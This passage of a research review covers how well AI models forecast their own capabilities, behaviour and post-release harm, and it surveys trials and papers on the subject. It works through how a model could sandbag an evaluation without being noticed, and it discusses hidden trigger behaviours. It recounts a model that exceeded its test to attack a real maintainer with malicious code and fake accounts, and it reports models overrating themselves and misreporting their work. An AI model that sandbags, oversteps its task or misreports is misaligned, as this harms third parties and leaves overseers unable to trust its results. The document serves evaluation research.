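Hunting for bugs lowered the estimates of all three models, but when most repairs fail, a model can look better calibrated just by lowering every estimate. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the fall on good repairs with the fall on bad ones. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on both, 11 points on the good repairs and 12 on the bad. Claude's fell by 8 and 16, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so these two probably did detect some real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the known results reduced its ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug hunt, but developers can only do this where results exist.

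Even with the bug hunt, no model's Brier score was better than the 0.25 that a judge gets by saying 50 percent every time. Asking several models didn't help much either. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a task would succeed, and only 13 percent of those agreements were right.

The two teams' findings about long tasks conflict. When Kaddour and colleagues showed judges the unfinished work of Claude Opus 4.5, the judges' average confidence in its success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, below the true success rate. Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. A model may rate its own progress more favorably than a fresh copy reviewing the work would, but the tasks and models also differed. The judges' growing doubts were not much use for predicting failure, because they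 grew about as much on the repairs that succeeded as on those that failed.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better calibrated when they answer questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.103 and an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for a human tester. Among the mid-sized Claude models, ECE fell from 0.17 for Sonnet 4 to 0.10 for Sonnet 4.6. But progress isn't uniform. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

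Forecasts of longer work are still poor. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions. They removed eight that were already solved when the model gave its estimates and five that were badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 62 percent, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, all with computer-checked proofs.

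The model solved nine of the 87 conjectures, and its forecasts were 51 points too high. This is probably partly because the list included only problems the model rated above 50 percent. If its estimates contain random error, such a list will contain a disproportionate number of problems that it overrated. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician deciding where to spend computing time should therefore use the ranking rather than the percentages.

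Programming agents also tend to overrate their own work, with one exception. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Yet on one large program, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both judged that the work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at about 70 percent. The true scores were 7 and 14.5.

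Given this exception, a developer who corrected for overconfidence by taking 20 points off every estimate would make Opus 5's estimates worse. The same correction could also fail for a single model when the work gets harder. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting tasks in a computer terminal. On the harder of two sets of tasks, they all lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. People show the same pattern, known as the hard–easy effect. Hathidara found that training an agent on the outcomes of finished household chores improved its estimates, so there is no reason to think this weakness is permanent where outcomes exist.

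### Better elicitation

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model may fail because it is incapable or because the tester used a poor prompt, gave it too little time or left out a tool it needed. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Even a repeated test can miss a capability. Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task once in 200 attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts, and can recognise a success, has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one. After 20 failures, the tester can conclude only that the success rate is probably below about 14 percent, and only for the same prompt, tools and budget.

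A success also has to be at the intended task. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced correct answers to two further conjectures by exploiting conditions that were missing from the written versions of the problems. Khaitan and colleagues did not count these answers because they left the intended problems unsolved. A score can also be too high if the marking is lax or the answers have leaked into the training text. The lower bound is reliable only after someone has ruled out these errors.

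The larger problem for calibration is that these questions can only be resolved as "yes". If a judge gives a 10 percent chance that better elicitation would let a model pass, a later success can count against that estimate, but no number of failures can settle the question as "no", because someone could always try harder. Over time, a scorekeeper would collect the "yes" cases and leave the rest open, so a judge who always said 100 percent would have a perfect record on the resolved questions.

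One remedy is to put limits in the question. "Will this team get the model to pass within three months, for under $50,000?" will have a yes or no answer by the end of the three months. A judge could practise on many such questions using older models, and learn how far a score usually rises after the first attempt. But this leaves the original question unanswered. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, after which anyone can retrain it, wants to know what the most resourceful user will manage over several years, and nobody can find that out by the release date.

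The experiments don't fit the charitable reading that overconfident models are estimating what they might do with several tries and better tools. Barkan and colleagues specified a single attempt on the short tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues had reviewers judge repairs that already existed.

### Helping someone do harm

Uplift is how much a model's help raises a person's chance of achieving something, compared with other available help. Researchers can't observe it in one person, who either had the model's help or didn't, so they have to give the model to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare their success rates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends always stating the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative. Without these details, two experts may disagree about whether a model "provides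 uplift" only because one is thinking of a student with a search engine and the other of a trained biologist with a laboratory.

Language models help beginners a lot on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little background in biology worked through eight sets of tasks, and those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without. The models often did even better working alone, so the novices weren't using the models' full capability.

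Results in a real laboratory were very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work alone for eight weeks on standard tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading language models of summer 2025. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

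There were only nine successes in all, so this result does not show that the models were useless. It is compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is decent evidence against a fivefold effect for people and models like those in the study, but it tells us little about smaller effects.

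The elicitation problem also arises in this trial, because the result depends on how well people use the model. Four in ten of the people with language models never uploaded a picture, although one could plausibly help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. However, those who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. A more skilled user, or a beginner with a newer model, might have done better. According to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Even then, a judge would get only about two outcomes a year, each about models that were already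 going out of date.

Other trials use expert opinion instead of laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts write attack plans with or without a model's help, and found material uplift in one of four categories of weapon. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan rated its quality and estimated its chance of success. This blinding makes the comparison between groups fairly trustworthy, but the estimated chances can't be checked because nobody will carry out the plans. If every estimate were twice the true chance, the ratio between the groups would still be right, but the difference between them would be doubled. Such estimates can look like outcomes in a table of results, but they are judgments that nobody has scored.

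### Forecasting the trials

The laboratory trial provided a rare chance to score experts on AI and biology against a known outcome. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to predict the success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The superforecasters in the title are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

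| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, or they may rarely have seen a beginner work without a teacher. They did better than the superforecasters on how much language models would multiply the chance of success. The virologists' medians imply a factor of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. One trial with nine successes can't settle which group understands uplift better, but it shows fairly clearly that most forecasters overrated the novices.

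In an earlier survey by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasters mostly expected AI to reach these capabilities no earlier than 2030, but it already had some of them when the institute published the survey.

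So experts underestimated how soon models would pass the tests, then overestimated how much models would help a beginner in the lab. These errors push an estimate of danger in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel. Someone who learns from the first error to expect more of AI will probably overestimate its practical help even more. Test scores and practical help differ enough that a record of predicting one is weak evidence of calibration on the other.

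When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A change of that size seems reasonable, since a beginner working alone is only one possible source of an outbreak. The trial tested their forecasts of laboratory work but could not test their views on how that work leads to outbreaks.

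### A real attempt

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and the necessary materials, and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find the materials, put the steps together and avoid getting caught. Results from such a trial could therefore greatly overestimate what someone can do outside it, or underestimate what they could do with a year to practise and help from two experienced friends.

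Estimates for whole projects are also very sensitive to overconfidence about their parts. Suppose a project has five steps, and a judge gives each a 90 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The judge's estimate for the whole project is then 59 percent. If the true chance for each step is 60 percent, the project's true chance is only 8 percent. An error of 30 points on each step, which is within the range Kaddour and colleagues found for coding, makes the final estimate more than seven times too high.

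Few outcomes are available to correct this judgment. People who attempt serious crimes and fail seldom report the attempt, and some who succeed are never identified. Computer attacks are common enough to provide some data, but data on biological attacks could take a very long time to accumulate. The chance of going ten years without the epidemic in the institute's survey is 97 percent if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two estimates.

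The judgment can change the outcome too. A developer who believes a model could help with an attack may add filters, watch for suspicious users or keep the model private. If no attack follows, the judgment may have been wrong, or the precautions may have worked.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Developers watch in particular for the ability to speed up AI research, because models that help build better models could make every other forecast out of date. The speedup is very hard to measure. Google DeepMind, for example, uses AI throughout its work, and it can't be compared with a lab that has the same people and computers but no AI, because no such lab exists.

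Google DeepMind's own account shows the difficulty. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said at the end of November 2026 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Models now help to design their successors, generate training data and fix faults. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, much faster than before.

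Quick releases don't show how large a factor AI was, because more computers or more staff could also have produced them. A steady pace would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose an index of a laboratory's progress rose by ten points a year both before and after the laboratory began using AI. Perhaps AI contributed nothing. Or perhaps the remaining problems had become harder and the index would have risen by only six points a year without AI, which would make AI a major factor even though progress hadn't sped up. An honest employee could defend either view. Google DeepMind also assesses itself here, and a report of self-improvement might please its investors but not its regulators.

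Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't solve this problem. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on whether an Anthropic model had made the company's employees four times as productive. Greenblatt writes in the essay's title that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if it had. Part of the dispute is probably about what "productive" means. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.6 times as fast. If the researcher then spends days waiting for an experiment to run, the gain is even smaller.

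A laboratory could have staff do some randomly chosen tasks with AI and others without. This would be worth doing, and it would quickly test forecasts of how long a task takes. It would not show how faster tasks affect the laboratory as a whole, because researchers share computers, build on one another's results and decide what to try next.

Another way to get an outcome would be to ask models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Someone else could then measure how much of the human method's gain the new method achieved. These tests would become less useful as the answers entered the training text of newer models.

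*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) used two unpublished research projects in a similar way. Agents had six days for each project and did all the engineering without help, but the projects' original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and people may be hard on a rival version of their own work. Still, the agents' failures included judging poorly what was publishable and being unable to abandon approaches that weren't working. A laboratory could easily have AI write nearly all its code while the pace of its research still depended in large part on people.

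### Which way the errors run

When a model overestimates its ability to carry out an attack, the error is on the side of caution, because the model looks more dangerous than it is. In protective work, overconfidence hides danger instead. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment vouched for faulty software. A developer who relied on such a reviewer to find security holes would feel safer after the review, even though many of the holes would still be open.

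Refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model could answer 80 percent of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge but refuses half of them. If the examiner marks refusals as wrong, the model may score only 40 percent, but a user who gets around the refusals gets correct answers to another 40 percent of the questions. Hong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving their participants models with no safety filters running.

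A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Whether it could do so convincingly depends on how well it knows its own abilities. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks, thinks it can solve 80 and wants to score 50. It picks 30 of the 80 at random to fail on purpose and tries the other 50. It can solve only about three quarters of those, so it scores about 38. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would fall far enough below their target score for an examiner to notice. That seems right if the examiner has a good idea of what the model should have scored, perhaps from earlier models or more thorough elicitation, but much less likely for an ability that no earlier model had.

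Overconfidence is therefore a modest safeguard against sandbagging, and better self-knowledge would remove that safeguard. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a separate section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If developers train models to predict their own results accurately, honest models will give more useful estimates, but a sandbagging model could also score exactly 50 more easily.

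## Judgments about how the model will behave

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a disposition depends on how often the model does something. A model that can write a convincing lie may almost never tell one, while a less capable model may lie often and badly. A forecast of behavior therefore has to state a rate and the situations it covers. For example, a forecaster might predict that a model will give in to 30 percent of users who wrongly dispute its answers to history questions.

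Rates like this are fairly easy to check, because a developer can put a model in the same situation 100 times and count how often it behaves a certain way. But long tasks that involve tools and people are expensive to set up, so developers may be tempted to ask the model what it would do instead of testing it.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI assistants, so a model could predict much of its own behavior from what is true of assistants in general. An accurate answer would therefore not show that the model has self-knowledge. Similarly, a driver who admits to speeding sometimes could be right just because most drivers speed. Self-knowledge matters most when a model is unusual, because general knowledge about AI assistants would then give the wrong answer.

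### Predicted and measured behavior

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of AI assistants in general. They measured behavior on nine evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- accuracy on academic questions
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
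- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists
- handing that customer over to a human
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in fictional workplaces

The study tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with these last three run both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

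Each evaluation is divided into conditions, such as academic subjects. A model might abandon 10 percent of its correct answers in chemistry and 40 percent in law. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a predicted rate in each condition and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, even if they are all too high or too low, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

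| Source of the prediction | Information provided | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
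| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | None about this model | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. When the test items were shown, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The advantage of the other models' answers is less likely to be chance, though it may come partly from averaging, which removes some of the random error in any one model's answers. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behavior. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.

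The best predictor used no input from the model itself. It requires measurements of other models in the same conditions, so it can't help where no model has been tested.

Two of the controls guard against reading too much into a low correlation, and the first allows for noise. If a model's true rate on a subject is 30 percent, a test of 20 questions could easily give 20 or 40 percent, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation that the noise allowed and dropped cases with too little reliable variation. When models could see the test items, their predictions of themselves typically reached only 27 percent of that limit, compared with 69 percent for the average behavior of other models.

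The second control estimates how much there was for a model to know about itself. If r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise allows, the share of reliable variation specific to the model is

1 − (r / c)²

For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56 percent. The measured share was only about 4 percent for academic accuracy, because the same subjects are hard for different models, but about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules. A failure of self-knowledge is therefore much more informative on the airline test.

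In the airline results, with the test items in view, models predicted their own rule-breaking better than they did when asked about AI agents in general (0.11 against −0.09). The same was true of handing customers over (0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted these behaviors about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so the improvement may not reflect self-knowledge. Each evaluation also had only seven conditions in the final test, so the differences are weak evidence either way.

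### The flattering bias

Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad conduct, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. Given only the description, they also predicted academic accuracy 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

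Part of the gap probably arises because models tend to treat "Would you lie?" as a request for a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and a question about 100 AI agents as a request for an estimate. In a check on the six smaller models, 72 percent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject of the question was changed to AI agents in general.

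Models might also be able to predict their bad conduct but conceal it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which the model reports how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, but not which ones. The predictions recovered from these counts did not correlate with behavior on the four evaluations tested. This makes concealment less likely as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out.

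Asking models about AI agents in general, instead of about themselves, reduces the bias but does not make the predictions more accurate. When models had only a description, it reduced the average understatement over all nine evaluations from 19 points to 7, but the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, rose slightly from 25 points to 27. On the test that offered points for wrong answers, models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high. The general question mostly replaces errors in one direction with errors in both, so it does little to help a developer who needs the rate for one particular behavior.

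### Limits of the design

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in any condition of the fictional workplace scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave these results out because there was no variation to predict, so this design doesn't count a model's correct prediction that it would never blackmail anyone. They were right to leave the results out, since badly behaved models also said "never", but this means that the reported correlations come from models and situations in which behavior varied.

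The correlations also test whether a model can predict where it will behave worse, not whether it can predict that it will behave worse than other models. On the airline and tool-use tests, the models saw only the start of a long interaction, so some of their errors may come from the difficulty of predicting the rest of the conversation.

More capable models may still give more accurate self-reports. On the four evaluations suited to this comparison, the three leading models' self-reports were barely better than those of the smaller models. The correlation was 0.02 higher, but the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from −0.12 to 0.17. Across all twelve entries, those with higher academic accuracy tended to give better self-reports, though this too could be chance.

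Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expectations before scoring the final test. Nine held, one partly held and three failed. In one of the failures, a sign of self-knowledge that had appeared in two development evaluations did not appear in the final test. The main finding, that questions about the model itself have no advantage, held up.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The earlier case for self-knowledge rests on much smaller predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about single replies, such as what the second letter of their answer would be or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer such questions about its own replies, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o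 predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama could.

The trained models were also better calibrated about their own replies. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. If it is calibrated, it should give a 70 percent chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own replies reduced its average error from 23.0 points to 8.7, while a model trained on another model's replies still had an error of 21.3. Llama's improvement is surprising because the training had shown only the most likely reply to each prompt, not how likely it was.

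Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by further training, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that a model produces its likely reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the reply was long, such as a film review. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in to a user's doubts. On that task, GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 74.5 percent for Llama itself.

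*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model could predict itself better than another model does just because the two models differ. A model's guess about any reply probably resembles the reply it would give itself, so it can predict itself well without any self-examination. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this during development. When they showed models academic questions and asked how a different, named model would score, the predictions fit the predicting model's own scores (0.28) better than the named model's scores (0.21).

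They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The two sets of findings are compatible because a model can learn to predict what it will say next without learning how often it gives in to pressure.

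Other researchers have trained models to behave in a particular way and then asked them to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky choices, and the models then called themselves risk-seeking. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model that Betley and colleagues had trained on insecure code could state that its code was insecure. In a follow-up, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features of the options, and it could report those weights accurately. General knowledge about AI assistants can't explain that result, because text about assistants wouldn't contain the random weights.

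These experiments show that a model can access some facts about its own behavior, but they tested only strong, simple tendencies recently trained into the model. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such self-awareness is easy to produce but limited to particular subjects, and that it does not always appear.

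It is much weaker when the behavior appears only in rare circumstances. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested seven versions of a small open model that had such hidden behaviors and one that had none. One version, for example, replied in French whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. They built an add-on for each version from its own training data, designed to keep the learned behavior active inside the model while it described itself. They compared this with an existing add-on that is trained once and then applied to any model.

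Kutsyk and Zieliński put 100 general questions to each version five times. With the tailored add-on, at least one of the five answers described the right behavior for 66 percent of questions, compared with 39 percent for the existing add-on. This measure is generous, because if each answer had only a 20 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, 67 percent of questions would still get at least one right answer. With the tailored add-on, 29 percent of all answers described an invented behavior, compared with 59 percent for the existing one. An auditor who didn't know the truth would therefore still have many false leads to follow.

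The reports don't seem to just repeat the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński built add-ons for the French-speaking version at five points in its training. Before the model had reliably learned to respond to the marker, at most 8 percent of questions produced a correct report, and afterwards more than half did. With the add-on, models also described tendencies that went beyond their training examples. For example, a model trained to answer trivia questions falsely would say that it generally tends to say untrue things. This result is less secure, because human raters accepted only about 30 percent of the reports that an AI judge had classed as describing a broader tendency.

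Both kinds of evidence are of limited use for making calibrated forecasts. It is important for an auditor to learn that a model sometimes gives false answers, but the auditor still doesn't know whether it does so once in ten conversations or once in ten thousand.

### Training on the record changes the behavior

A developer could measure how often a model behaves in a certain way and train the model to report that rate. Suppose a model gives in to mistaken users 40 percent of the time, and the developer trains it to say so. If the training also lowers the rate to 25 percent, the model's self-report is 15 points too high. The developer can measure again and retrain, but the behavior may change again. Repeating the process produces an accurate self-report only if the changes shrink from round to round.

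Blandfort and Pawar tested one round of this on four models. They measured how much a model's answers about its conduct depended on whether "yes" or "no" affirmed the behavior. They trained each model on its own rates of saying yes, then tested its predictions and its behavior on 40 kinds of question left out of the training.

| Model | Correlation with own behavior before training | After training, with new behavior | After training, with old behavior | Change in behavior |
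|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at predicting their own behavior. Qwen shows the problem most clearly, because after training it described its old behavior better than its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behavior changed most, also partly described its old behavior. Llama's correlations suggest that its predictions mostly moved with its behavior, but after a shift of 27 points, the predicted level could still be far off.

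Training can also improve a model's predictions of its own behavior by making it behave more like other models. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22 during training, while the correlation between its behavior and the average of other models rose by 0.13. So more than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could have come from Llama becoming easier for anyone to predict. The gains did not extend consistently to the other evaluations.

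A developer can instead give the model the record to read, which avoids changing the model. But Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models' behavior better than the models themselves did, so there is little reason to have a model interpret its own record.

### Other situations

A record also has to cover the situations that matter. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, then measured behavior in them. The rates in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behavior in the original tests. Giving the original items to the model that wrote the scenarios did not help. The workplace scenarios were an exception, with a correlation of 0.56 when that model had only the description. Noise may explain some of the low correlations elsewhere, but behavior in one set of situations is evidently not a dependable guide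 to behavior in others that sound similar.

The same difficulty arises when a model goes from answering questions about a situation to acting in it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, the company's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

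During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation, adding more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more information, the model more often said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it continued attacking just as often. With the most information, it continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

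Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The researchers asked whether attacking would be harmful, and a model could answer yes and attack anyway without contradicting itself, so this was not a direct test of self-prediction. But people often treat a model's moral judgments as a forecast of its conduct, and here that forecast would have been badly wrong. Asking about harm may also lead a model to consider it when the task alone would not. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues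 suspect that training to complete tasks has favored convenient conclusions, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

General knowledge of AI models would not have given much warning either. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 percent or less for the other four models, some of which often suspected a test. Predicting Mythos 5's rate from the average of the other seven would have given about 7 percent. The average behavior of other models was the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, where it showed which situations were riskier for a typical model, but it can't show that one model is far more dangerous than the rest.

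## Judgments about the harm a release will cause

The harm a model does after release depends on how it behaves, how many people use it, and what prevents a bad reply from leading to an injury or a loss. Some harm is common enough for a developer to forecast its rate and check the forecast. If a chatbot invents the result of a web search in one reply out of 500, a service that sends a million replies a day will send 2,000 invented results a day, and the developer can find out within a week whether it forecast the rate correctly. The same safety report may also forecast the rate of serious accidents, but one may happen once in ten years, or never, so outcomes will not soon correct that forecast.

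### Replaying old conversations

For common misbehavior, OpenAI has built something close to a rain forecaster's routine. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced the method in June 2026, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works and how well it did. It has five steps:

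1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an earlier model. Cut each one off after a message from the user and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade every reply against a fixed description of each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
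5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The forecast is a count of what the new model did in a realistic setting, not the model's own estimate of how often it will misbehave, so the poor quality of models' self-reports does not affect it. AI judgment affects the forecast only through the search and the grader (GPT-5 Thinking).

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to telling users that the model is working in the background when it isn't. For the main test, on GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but after the release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime.

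They compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate of a behavior changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and the existing tests in seven (54 percent). This comparison covers only the nine kinds of disallowed content that the existing tests measure. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they had found no bad replies from either model and so predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was correct in nine of ten cases and the existing tests in seven, a much smaller gap.

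The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of forecast and outcome from three releases. But almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the real rates works out at about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

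| Behavior (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
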